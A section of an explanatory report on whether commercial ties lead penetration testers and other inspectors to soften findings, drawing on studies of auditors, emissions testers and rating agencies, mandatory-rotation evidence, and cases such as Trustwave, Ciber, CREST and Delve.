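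In another experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each side. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first gave their clients an opinion, then wrote a valuation that only the researchers would see. They earned a bonus if this valuation was close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

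The advisers knew that they were biased but underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought that their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. Some advisers had a fixed fee, while others earned more if their client did well or chose to give them future business. The private valuations did not differ significantly between these groups, although a study of only 56 advisers could have missed a moderate difference. In a third experiment, it made no significant difference whether advisers had chatted with their clients or never met them.

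These advisers' job was to help one side in a negotiation, which is not a penetration tester's job. Forensic experts are a closer match, because courts expect them to be impartial whoever hires them. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard risk scales. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations.

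Lawyers could not have caused the difference by picking sympathetic experts, because the researchers decided which side each expert would believe they were working for. The experts' task resembles scoring a weakness with CVSS from written evidence. If belief about the client affected severity ratings as much, an experiment would need only about 22 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

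*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowledge. If this happens to penetration testers, threats of punishment will have limited effect, because a tester who sincerely believes that a finding is of medium severity isn't knowingly understating it. A fixed fee may not be enough either, because the tester would probably also have to stop thinking of the tested organisation as the client.

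### From pollution to penetration testing

Factories in Gujarat had little use for an accurate audit, because they already knew roughly how much pollution they were releasing and an honest report could only bring them trouble. Many organisations that buy penetration tests want to find their weaknesses, so their reports are probably more honest to begin with, and a similar reform would probably improve them less. The comparison with Gujarat works best for tests that a client buys only to show to others.

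Gujarat's auditors were also paid too little to do the work, and the reform nearly doubled their average fee. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from auditors taking measurements they had previously made up. A client that already pays £12,000 for ten days of testing would not get this benefit, though one that buys the cheapest test before a deadline might.

The repeat measurement is the hardest part of the reform to copy. Two competent people who sample the same pipe ten days apart should get similar results, apart from ordinary changes in the factory's output. But competent penetration testers often find different flaws in the same system, so a single repeat test would rarely expose a dishonest tester.

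A regulator would need many tests to detect a pattern of omitted findings. Suppose an honest tester misses 20% of serious flaws, while an equally skilled tester also leaves a quarter of its serious findings out of its reports, so 40% of the flaws are missing. Even with a perfect list of each system's flaws, the regulator would have to check about 36 serious flaws for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each system had two serious flaws and the regulator checked one test in five, as in Gujarat, this would take about 90 tests. If the tester left out only one serious finding in twenty, it would take about 2,000.

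The regulator would have a perfect list of flaws only if it planted them itself, which is dangerous on a live system and expensive on a copy. Without such a list, paying testers for accuracy is difficult too. Paying for each finding would encourage them to pad their reports, and paying for agreement with a second tester would penalize anyone who found something unusual. The regulator could still pay a bonus for accurate severity ratings, which a second assessor can check, even if nobody could measure how many flaws a tester had missed.

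Penetration testing has thresholds where suspicious scores might cluster. If a client cannot launch a product with open high-risk findings, an unusual number of CVSS scores just below 7.0 would be worth investigating. But the fixed weights in CVSS make some scores more common than others. Clients may also fix high-risk flaws and leave the medium ones, which would produce a similar pattern in retest reports. In Gujarat, the researchers could rule out innocent explanations only because they had the repeat measurements.

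Clients also lose more from random assignment where inspectors' skills vary more. Gujarat's auditors used the same standard methods, so a factory lost little by getting one firm instead of another. A tester who is excellent with web applications may be nearly useless on factory control equipment, so a regulator would have to draw from separate lists of specialists. Vannutelli found that random assignment helped more where the auditors had more expertise, which is another reason to restrict who can enter the draw.

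Changing testers often would waste what each one learns about a client's network. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning inspectors for longer than a year in trades where getting to know a client is expensive. Changing inspectors can also affect their effort in unexpected ways. In a laboratory experiment on compulsory rotation reported by Thomson Reuters (2015), auditors facing managers who reported aggressively were more likely to put in little effort than to be sceptical. An assigned tester with a guaranteed fee could likewise do the minimum, and the client would find it hard to prove.

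Giving a penetration tester access is also riskier than giving it to a pollution auditor, who needs a sample from a pipe or chimney. The tester may need passwords and source code, can crash a live system by mistake, and leaves with a list of ways to break in. Each repeat test would give this knowledge to another firm. Clients therefore have a legitimate reason to want a say in who tests them, and a regulator that ignored it could make them less secure.

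The Italian draw is a possible compromise. The local office of the interior ministry draws three names for each vacancy, and the municipality must appoint the first unless that person refuses or is legally ineligible, for example because they recently sat on the council. About a fifth of those drawn first refused, but fewer than 3% of municipalities needed a second draw. Under a similar rule, a client could reject a tester who lacked a security clearance or worked for a competitor, but could not choose the most lenient of the three.

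None of this would help much if the client still set the scope. Gujarat's rules specified the pollutants to measure and the format of the report, so a factory could not ask its auditor to skip its dirtiest pipe. A penetration-testing client can leave its weakest server out of the scope, and even an honest report from an assigned tester would then not cover it. Whoever assigns the tester would also have to approve the scope, which requires knowing what systems the client has.

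The factories cleaned up because honest reports could cost them money. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in over 70% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. Most penetration-testing clients face no comparable penalty for what a report contains. They may still repair a weakness, because a break-in would hurt them as well as others. But if a break-in would mostly harm outsiders, a more honest report may change little unless someone other than the client reads it and can insist on repairs.

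## Records of repeat business and mandatory rotation

Experiments on inspectors are rare, but inspection companies and regulators keep records of millions of ordinary inspections. Researchers who searched these records have found signs that commercial ties make inspectors lenient, although most of the effects are far smaller than in the Gujarat experiment. Evidence on mandatory rotation, the usual remedy, is mixed. Auditors seem most careful when they are about to leave a client, but a new audit firm may do worse work in its first few years than later.

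### Factory auditors who return

Many clothing and electronics brands use auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on wages, working hours and safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2009. The auditors recorded 6.5 violations per audit on average. They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, and 8% fewer when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit.

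Factories fix problems between audits, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect of familiarity. On average, auditors found nearly three fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. Short and colleagues therefore compared audits of the same factory and controlled for how many it had already had.

The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had little chance to shop for a lenient auditor. Its report still tended to be milder, which suggests that payment has some influence even when the payer can't choose the auditor.

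Nobody inspected the factories again, so it is unclear whether the auditors overlooked the unreported violations or deliberately left them out. A returning auditor may be friendly with the factory's managers, or may look in the same places as last time. Short and colleagues advise brands to make auditing companies rotate their staff, which could help in either case. But several managers at auditing companies said sending the same people back made audits quicker and cheaper.

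The effect of familiarity was also modest, at about 0.3 violations per audit. This is roughly the same as the difference associated with two extra training courses for the best-trained member of the team.

### Emissions tests and competition

In New York State, private garages test cars for excessive emissions at a price the state sets. Garages can't compete on price, so one of the best ways to please a driver is to pass the car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at about 11,400 garages from 2007 to 2010. Garages passed 93% of cars, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

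This is a rare measurement of how much business an inspector loses by giving bad news. In the earlier example of a penetration tester with an 85% chance of renewal, an equal relative drop would lower the chance to about 76% and cost the tester about £7,200 in future business, much less than the £23,000 in the main example. The comparison is rough, because a driver can change garages far more easily than a company can change testers.

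Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by only about 0.09 percentage points, but that meant passing roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had rivals nearby.

A difference in the rules for older and newer cars helped Bennett and colleagues identify cheating as the likely cause. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before the test, but this also resets some of the computer's self-checks, leaving them incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the trick was easier with the older cars. Extra competitors raised pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect on those for newer cars. Penetration testers may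 likewise soften reports mostly where the rules give them discretion, for instance in severity ratings.

Garages in their first year of testing responded about four times as strongly to rivals as established garages did, although new garages with no rivals nearby were slightly stricter than average. This suggests a risk in mandatory rotation, because penetration testers who regularly lose clients to a time limit must keep competing for new ones.

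In Chile, competition had a much larger effect. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) covers over 15 million inspections of older vehicles. When the government let another company into a local market, the chance that a car passed at an existing station rose by nearly ten percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test rose by about five points from 90%, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new station opened, perhaps because existing stations wanted a reputation for easy passes.

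The increase was largest where a single company had previously held a monopoly. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had many competitors. They also found almost no effect when they applied Bennett's method to Santiago, Chile's crowded capital. Clients in Britain can choose among many penetration-testing firms, so a study comparing regions with more and fewer testers might find little difference even if softening were common everywhere.

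### Bond ratings when the issuer starts to pay

Until the early 1970s, investors paid credit rating agencies for bond ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those changes, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment systems.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than those Moody's gave the same bonds. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The comparison with Moody's let Jiang and colleagues rule out a general improvement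 in the bonds as the cause.

But S&P's new ratings may have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired. In its analysis, the more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher future profits, and issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid agencies. A penetration tester's rating can likewise become more accurate when the tester lowers it because the client has proved that an attacker would need a login. A milder rating is evidence of softening only if later events or a fresh review of the evidence show that the original was more accurate.

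Both explanations could be partly right. The increases were concentrated where S&P had most to gain, which looks like favouritism, but issuers with the most at stake may also have tried hardest to explain their finances.

Making the reader pay does not guarantee strict ratings either. Qin and Zhou compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor they worked for. Similarly, a customer who hired a penetration tester to examine a supplier might welcome a harsh report because it would help them bargain for a lower price.

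### Changing the partner and changing the firm

In financial auditing, partner rotation replaces the senior accountant who leads the audit with a colleague from the same firm, while firm rotation replaces the firm with a competitor. The United States requires partner rotation and decided against firm rotation. According to *Investors' Perceptions on Mandatory Auditor Rotation*, the European Union required partner rotation in 2006 and firm rotation in 2014.

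Some of the best evidence for partner rotation comes from China, where researchers had records of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts. Lennox, Wu and Zhang found higher-quality audits in the years immediately around a mandatory change of partner (*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, 2014). Accounting and Business (2018) reports that auditors adjusted the accounts in three-quarters of cases just before or after a change. Supporters of rotation expect an improvement because the new partner brings a fresh perspective and in effect reviews the old partner's work. An outgoing partner who expects this review has good reason to correct mistakes before leaving.

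The new partner may not be very independent of the old one, though. CUHK Business School has questioned how well rotation works in China when the incoming and outgoing auditors have close connections. A junior colleague who owes a promotion to the previous partner may hesitate to reopen that partner's decisions.

Italy has required firm rotation for much longer than most countries. Until 2006, listed companies appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice before having to change firms. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, studied non-financial companies from 1985 to 2004. Auditors were more conservative in the last three-year term, when they could not be reappointed, than in the first two. Companies' accounts showed fewer signs of inflated short-term assets and recorded losses sooner. The researchers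 took this caution as a sign of better auditing, although an auditor can also be too cautious.

One explanation is that the auditor can no longer hope to be reappointed, and another is that it knows the company better in its seventh year than in its second. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra, Pettinicchio and colleagues, 2015), another Italian study, found lower-quality accounts in the first three years after a change of firm than in later years. New auditors gave a discount in the first year but later more than recovered it through higher fees. The study concluded that Italy's experience did not support compulsory rotation.

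Disciplinary records also suggest that the early years of an audit appointment are risky. Cameran and colleagues cite figures showing that 58% of the Italian regulator's sanctions against audit partners concerned the first three years. Most companies kept their auditor for the full nine years, so if the sanctions had been spread evenly, only about a third would have concerned those first three years.

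Both Italian studies find the best work towards the end of an appointment, so it is hard to separate the effects of knowledge from those of incentives. Vannutelli's study of Italian town halls suggests that the hope of renewal matters, since the gains were larger where the outgoing auditor could have served a second term.

Requiring both partners and firms to rotate may create a new problem by leaving some partners little time with a client. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2025) examines this in Italian audits. If a partner can serve for seven years and the firm for nine, a second partner who takes over after seven years has at most two years with the client. That partner has little reason to spend time learning the business, but also little future income from the client to protect. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, describes the same trade-off for the EU's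 double rule, which may bring fresh eyes more often but weaken auditors' incentive to learn about each client.

### Why voluntary changes can mislead

Suppose a study of thousands of penetration-test reports found that testers in their first year with a client reported twice as many serious flaws as testers in their fifth. The long-serving testers might be lenient, but their clients might also have spent those years repairing flaws. Well-run companies may keep suppliers longer and have safer systems. Other clients may have changed testers just after a break-in, when they wanted a thorough test and agreed to a wider scope.

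Comparing each client with itself over time, as Short and colleagues did with factories, removes the effect of fixed differences between clients. It can't separate the effect of a new tester from that of new systems when a client changes both together, for example after buying another company. It also can't distinguish flaws a tester missed from flaws the tester found but left out of the report.

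*Auditor tenure and auditor change* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2009), an earlier study of Italian companies, found that audit quality tended to improve after a voluntary change of auditor and worsen after a compulsory one. Companies that change by choice may have found an auditor who suits them better, or may have decided to improve their accounts anyway. Evidence from voluntary changes could therefore make compulsory rotation look better than it is.

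A compulsory change of tester on a fixed date is more informative than a voluntary one, because the date does not depend on the state of the client's systems. But the client usually still chooses the successor. If cautious clients pick strict testers and careless ones pick lenient testers, a comparison of the new testers' reports will partly reflect differences between the clients who hired them.

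### How a time limit changes a tester's incentives

No published study seems to have compared penetration-test reports before and after a compulsory change of tester, so predictions about its effect have to be based on other trades and simple models. In the earlier example, which had no limit on renewals, a harsh report lowered the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points and cost the tester about £23,000.

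Now suppose that the tester can serve each client for at most three years. A harsh report in the third year costs nothing, because the contract is ending anyway. In the second year, the tester risks one more year's margin:

0.9 × 0.30 × £20,000 = £5,400

In the first year, the testing firm risks losing up to two more years of the client's business, worth £35,300 at the start of the second year, so its expected loss is about £9,500.

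The limit also makes the threat of losing other clients a weaker restraint on the tester, because each brings in less future business. Each was worth about £65,000 beyond the current year without a limit, but a three-year limit reduces the average to about £15,600 for a firm that wins the same number of new clients every year. The table shows how many other clients a tester would need before the threat of losing them all made softening unprofitable, assuming that 2% of softened reports come to light.

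| Point in the contract | Expected loss from a harsh report | Other clients needed |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | £23,000 | 18 |
| First year of three | £9,500 | 31 |
| Second year of three | £5,400 | 18 |
| Third year of three | nothing | none |

In this model, rotation makes the last report more trustworthy and the first one less so, which broadly fits the Italian audit results. The effect also depends on the length of the limit. With a nine-year limit like Italy's, a harsh report in the first year would still cost about £20,300, almost as much as with no limit.

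The model leaves out the contracts a tester hopes to win from new clients, which matter more when every client eventually has to leave. Rotation therefore makes a reputation for thoroughness more valuable if new clients want their flaws found, or a reputation for leniency more valuable if they want a clean report to show their customers.

### New methods and a check on the predecessor

Rotation can reveal more flaws even if every tester is honest, because skilled testers notice different ones. Suppose 40% of testers would notice a certain flaw. Three different testers, one each year, would have a 78% chance of finding it between them, while one tester who used the same methods every year might have only a 40% chance after three years.

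A tester who leaves a flaw out of a report also knows that a successor may find it. This deters omissions less than it does in auditing, because the successor can rarely tell whether the previous tester hid the flaw or missed it. The successor also reports to the same client, who may have asked for the omission. A customer who receives only the latest attestation letter won't learn that the two testers disagreed.

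Lowered severity ratings are easier to expose. If the previous tester rated a flaw medium and the new tester rates the same unrepaired flaw high, the new tester can explain which judgement changed. To avoid following the predecessor, the new tester could test the system before reading the old report, then account for any differences.

### The costs of starting again

A new tester has to learn how the client's systems fit together. Suppose this takes two days of a ten-day test, and the tester also cut two days to win the contract with a 20% discount. That leaves six days for finding flaws, compared with perhaps ten for the previous tester, who already knew the network. The new report might then contain fewer findings even if the new tester is stricter.

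Good records reduce the knowledge lost when a client changes testers. The old tester can hand over network maps, working notes and details of failed attacks, so that the new tester doesn't repeat them. But the client has to require this in the contract, because a departing tester has little reason to help a competitor.

Every change of tester also gives another firm a list of the client's weaknesses. Over nine years, three firms would hold that information under a three-year limit, and nine would under a yearly change. The contract can require a tester to delete its files, but the client can't easily confirm the deletion, and the tester's staff will remember some of what they found. This matters most for systems that take years to repair, because an old report may still describe a way in.

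### A client that still chooses the successor

Mandatory rotation makes a client change testers but still lets it choose the next one. Bond issuers use a similar freedom when they choose rating agencies. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* shows that new bonds are more likely to have ratings from agencies that tend to favour the company issuing them. The pattern is strongest for bonds with only one rating. Issuers also often delay less favourable ratings until after they have sold the bond.

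In the earlier example of strict and lenient testers, lenient firms ended up with 75% of the market when clients chose replacements at random. A three-year limit on keeping the same firm would reduce that share to about 55%, because lenient firms could no longer keep clients longer than that. If clients chose a lenient firm 70% of the time, the limit would reduce the share from 87.5% to about 74%. Even changing firms every year would not bring it below 70%, because clients would still choose lenient firms 70% of the time.

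Barahona and colleagues suggest a different way to limit choice in vehicle inspections. The government would assign each driver to a station, and a driver who wanted another would pay a tax or trade places with someone else. A similar charge for rejecting an assigned penetration testing firm would let a client avoid an unsuitable one while making it more expensive to shop for a lenient one. The charge would have to be high, since a company about to lose a large sale could easily afford a few hundred pounds.

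### New people, a new firm or two firms at once

Changing the people while keeping the firm is the cheapest option. The firm keeps its notes, and the client's secrets don't spread to a competitor. New people bring some new skills, and the factory and Chinese audit studies suggest that this can make reports somewhat fuller. But the firm still wants next year's contract, and the new team will probably use the same tools and grading policy. If the previous lead tester reviews the report, the change may achieve little. A firm with four testers may have no one suitable to rotate in.

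Changing the firm ends the old firm's hope of renewal and brings a bigger change of methods. It also has the highest start-up costs, and the Italian evidence is a reason to expect weaker work from the new firm at first. A limit of three to five years with one firm would probably suit most clients better than a yearly change, which would repeat those costs in every test. The client would have to fix the end date in advance, because a tester who hopes for an extension could still lose business by displeasing the client.

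Two firms testing the same systems in the same year would find more flaws, and each would know that the other might find what it left out, but this would double the cost. A client could instead alternate between two firms, each testing every second year. Both would get to know the systems, and only two firms would hold the client's secrets. But both would want to keep the client's business, so neither would have the freedom of a tester in its final year under mandatory rotation.

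Agreement between the two firms does not prove that their reports are accurate. An investor who began comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings in 1975, when both already charged issuers, would have seen no sign that either had changed. Two testers could likewise agree because both depend on the same client. A customer would learn more from parallel tests if it chose one of the firms and received both reports directly.

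## Lawsuits, discipline and scandals involving security assessors

Public disputes over security assessors are rare, and none of the best-known ones seems to have ended with a finding that an assessor softened a report to please a client. Most involve breach investigators, compliance auditors or testing laboratories rather than penetration testers, but they are still useful because the firms are publicly identified and some of the evidence is public. Several ended before a court had tested the allegations, so often only the accusations in a lawsuit are available.

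### Affinity Gaming and Trustwave

In 2013, hackers stole customers' card numbers from Affinity Gaming, which owns 11 American casinos. Affinity hired the security firm Trustwave to investigate and remove the threat. According to Affinity's complaint, quoted in Melendez's *Security Firm Sued Over Alleged Failure To End Casino Cyberattack*, Trustwave reported that the breach was "contained", but Affinity soon learned that its systems were still compromised. A second firm, Mandiant, concluded that the break-in had continued before and after Trustwave declared it over.

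Affinity sued Trustwave in December 2015, in one of the first cases of its kind. It claimed that Trustwave had examined only a small subset of Affinity's systems and overlooked several signs of the intrusion. Trustwave told SecurityWeek that it disputed the allegations and would defend itself vigorously.

In September 2016, a federal judge in Nevada let Affinity proceed with its claims of fraud and breach of contract. The judge dismissed its claims of gross negligence and negligent misrepresentation but allowed it to amend them, according to Stein Mitchell's *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row*. At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Law360's *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc* lists no later developments, and no verdict or settlement terms seem to have become public.

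If Affinity's account is accurate, narrow scope and poor work explain the failure better than leniency does. A company whose customers' card numbers have just been stolen very much wants to know whether the intruders have gone. But as the security consultant Jacob Williams pointed out in *Casino company rolls dice on first of its kind data breach case*, it also wants to reopen quickly and cheaply, which can lead to a small investigation. Affinity said it had trusted the scope Trustwave proposed. The article suggests involving the client's insurer, which should understand security better than the client and has its own money at stake.

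Mandiant's findings don't prove that Trustwave was careless, since competent people often miss what others find.

### The banks that sued over the Target breach

When hackers stole 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013, the banks that had issued the cards faced the cost of cancelling and replacing them. Two of these banks, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank, sued Target and Trustwave in March 2014, claiming that Target had hired Trustwave to protect and monitor its systems. They sought at least $5 million, according to American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target*.

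Both banks withdrew their suit about a week later. Trustwave's chief executive, Robert McCullen, had replied that Target never outsourced its data security to Trustwave. Hemenway (2014), in *Banks withdraw suit against Trustwave, Target*, thought this denial had ended the case, but the banks gave no reason for withdrawing. They asked the court to dismiss the suit without prejudice, which generally leaves a plaintiff free to sue again (Digital Transactions, *Banks That Sued Trustwave and Target Have Second Thoughts and Withdraw Lawsuit*), and the court never ruled on Trustwave's work.

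Trustwave may still have assessed Target even if it did not monitor the company. Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave* reports that Trustwave told Target two months before the breach that the retailer complied with the card industry's security standards. The assessment may have been careless or lenient, or it may have been correct, since a company can meet a standard and still be open to attack.

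The banks were relying parties with a lot to lose, but they had not chosen Target's assessor and had no contract with it. Their suit might have helped establish whether a relying party can recover its losses from an assessor, but it ended too soon to do so.

### The laboratories that tested voting machines

In the early 2000s, companies that made electronic voting machines hired private laboratories to check the machines against federal standards. The digital rights group EFF noted that critics regularly attacked these reviews for their lack of transparency. The largest laboratory, Ciber, had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems.

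In the summer of 2006, the federal Election Assistance Commission began inspecting the laboratories that tested voting machines more closely. It found that Ciber was not following its own quality-control procedures and could not document that it had carried out every required test. Before that year's congressional elections, the commission temporarily barred Ciber from approving new machines, but it did not announce the ban. The public learned of it in January 2007 from a New York Times report, *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007).

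The commission's findings concerned competence and quality control, and missing records don't prove that Ciber skipped the tests. The client relationship may have contributed to the problems, because a manufacturer that wants quick approval has little reason to complain about a skipped test. But Ciber was also testing machines for New York State, which was deciding what to buy, under a contract worth $3 million according to Computerwoche's *New York halts e-voting machine testing*. Analysts hired by the state criticised Ciber's test plans too. If its work was poor even for a buyer, leniency towards manufacturers can't fully explain it.

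A law passed in 2002 required the Election Assistance Commission to set up a system for accrediting laboratories, with technical evaluations by NIST, the national standards institute. In *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application*, Wilkey (2007) asked the commissioners to end Ciber's application for interim accreditation, and they did so in June 2007. The commission told state officials in a letter that Ciber had failed to report a change in key staff (Election Assistance Commission, 2007). It had also found other breaches of its requirements, and it had already closed the interim programme in February.

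Ciber recovered in October 2008, when the Election Assistance Commission accredited it. NIST (2008) had recommended this after a technical evaluation. The commission's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab* (2008) mentions a separate review of matters such as conflict-of-interest policies, and a plan to observe Ciber's testing on site. The commission also suspended a second laboratory, SysTest, for failing to comply with national standards, according to The Colorado Independent's *Electronic voting machine lab suspended by feds over performance concerns*.

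Federal accreditation therefore let someone other than the manufacturer inspect a laboratory's records and stop its work, but manufacturers still hired the laboratories. Inspectors reading a file can find missing records and unreported staff changes much more easily than a lenient judgement about whether a flaw matters.

### Leaked examination notes at CREST

In August 2020, CREST, the industry body that examines British penetration testers, learned that someone had posted cheat sheets for its exams online, alongside training material from NCC Group, one of the largest testing firms. According to the satirical Pwnie Awards' *The 2020 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2020), CREST had to investigate a powerful member that also employed CREST's chairman.

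The chairman stepped aside during the inquiry, and CREST appointed a former police officer to investigate. Vumetric's *CREST exam cheat-sheet scandal* (2020) reports that the head of another security company became interim chairman. Some people in the industry had doubted that CREST could investigate NCC Group fairly.

A year later, CREST found NCC Group, as the employer, "vicariously responsible" for the employees involved. Hundreds of files had appeared online, but CREST considered only 25 problematic, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021). NCC Group (2021) accepted CREST's requirements. It stressed that the conduct dated from about 2012 to 2014, and that the investigator had found no evidence that the company knew about it or that any of its candidates gained an unfair advantage.

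Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (2021) reports that some people were unhappy that those involved went largely unpunished. CREST refused to publish the investigator's full report because it contained information given in confidence, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). So CREST was willing to find against a large member, but outsiders can't judge whether the penalty fitted the evidence or whether a small firm would have been treated the same way.

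The affair was about how testers prove their competence, and no client had influenced a report. But CREST was in a similar position to a tester, because it had to judge an organisation it had close ties with.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits such as SOC 2. In March 2026, a client using the pseudonym DeepDelver accused it of fraud. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company supplied fabricated evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver also claimed that over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient, and that Delve relied on auditors who approved its reports without real checks.

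According to DeepDelver's account, their employer negotiated Delve's price for SOC 2 down from $15,000 to $6,000, and Delve included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. At Pen Test Partners' list price, 200 hours (25 eight-hour days) would cost £30,000 before tax, so a buyer might wonder what Delve's test would consist of. DeepDelver also alleged that the public web page Delve provided listed a penetration test among the company's security measures, although the company had only had a vulnerability scan.

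Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues audit reports or fakes evidence. Delve says that independent, licensed auditors issue the reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor or take one from its network. It describes the board minutes as templates for customers to adapt, and attributes similarities between reports to the standards they all follow.

Delve says its customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test their security controls. This could be innocent, since a SOC 2 report normally includes the customer's description of its systems. It would be a serious problem if the draft already contained the auditor's conclusions.

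Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later admitted in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew, and wrote that it was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that interacted with audits. But Kaushik maintained that the posts contained fabricated claims and data taken out of context, and that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal its files. Even if the files were stolen, they could be genuine, so the theft would not settle whether the allegations are accurate.

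Delve also offered its customers free new audits and penetration tests and promised to connect them with the auditors and testers. These tests would be more convincing if the customers' own clients chose the testers.

The main allegations were still unproven in spring 2026, and no court or professional body seems to have published a finding on them. Accorp denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. CorrMag reports that a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which hires people to train AI, also names Delve as a defendant because Delve had certified another company in the case.

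If DeepDelver is right, the commercial relationship was a large part of the problem. Clients wanted a certificate quickly, and Delve could send an auditor a lot of work. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, so an auditor who displeased it might lose hundreds of clients at once. DeAngelo's argument that a firm with many clients can risk upsetting one fails when a single intermediary supplies most of those clients.

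The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has since tightened its checks on SOC 2 auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that some audit firms rely too heavily on compliance software, so accountants who review another firm's work may need to compare about five of its audits for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. The same method could catch a penetration tester who recycles reports, but probably not one who lowers the rating of a single serious finding.

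### Why most disputes stay private

Most clients who are unhappy with a tester have little to gain by suing, because testing contracts often limit the tester's liability, for example to the fee or a small multiple of it. Suppose a client pays £12,000 for a test, the tester leaves a serious flaw out of the report, and a break-in through that flaw costs the client £2 million. If the contract limits liability to the fee, the client can recover at most £12,000, which is probably less than the lawsuit would cost.

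These limits are often reasonable. Nobody can promise to find every flaw in ten days, and a tester who had to cover clients' losses from every missed flaw would charge far more. But the limits also reduce what a tester stands to lose by softening a report.

A contract usually can't protect a firm from liability for its own deliberate fraud. A client with large losses therefore has a legal reason to allege fraud as well as carelessness, so the accusation alone is weak evidence of dishonesty.

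Relying parties are in an even weaker position because they usually have no contract with the tester, and the report may state that only the client can rely on it. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone outside the contract. A client could name its main customers in the contract and give them a right to rely on the report, but the tester would probably charge more for the added risk.

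A lawsuit can also embarrass the client, which may have to reveal its security weaknesses in court and explain why it agreed to a narrow scope or ignored earlier findings. If the client had asked the tester to soften the report, its comments on the draft would help the tester's defence. Both sides may prefer a private settlement, often with a promise not to discuss it.

Confidentiality terms keep reports away from attackers, but they also protect the tester from criticism, because outsiders can't compare the report with what happened later. Some contracts also restrict what customers may publish about the service, as Rahaman and colleagues found with card-industry scanners.

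All this weakens the argument that reputation keeps testers honest. Suppose that one softened finding in ten leads to a break-in, investigators trace half of these break-ins to the flaw, and the tester's role becomes public in one in ten of those cases. Only 0.5% of softened findings would then be exposed, compared with the 2% assumed in the earlier example. Exposure would have to cost the tester about £4.6 million, instead of £1.15 million, to outweigh the business it could lose by reporting honestly.

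The small number of public scandals is therefore poor evidence that testers rarely soften their reports, and no evidence that they often do. A firm that misses obvious flaws can also get a bad reputation among security managers, who can warn one another privately, but a client who asked for a mild report and got one has no reason to complain.

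## Official schemes that limit the client's choice of tester

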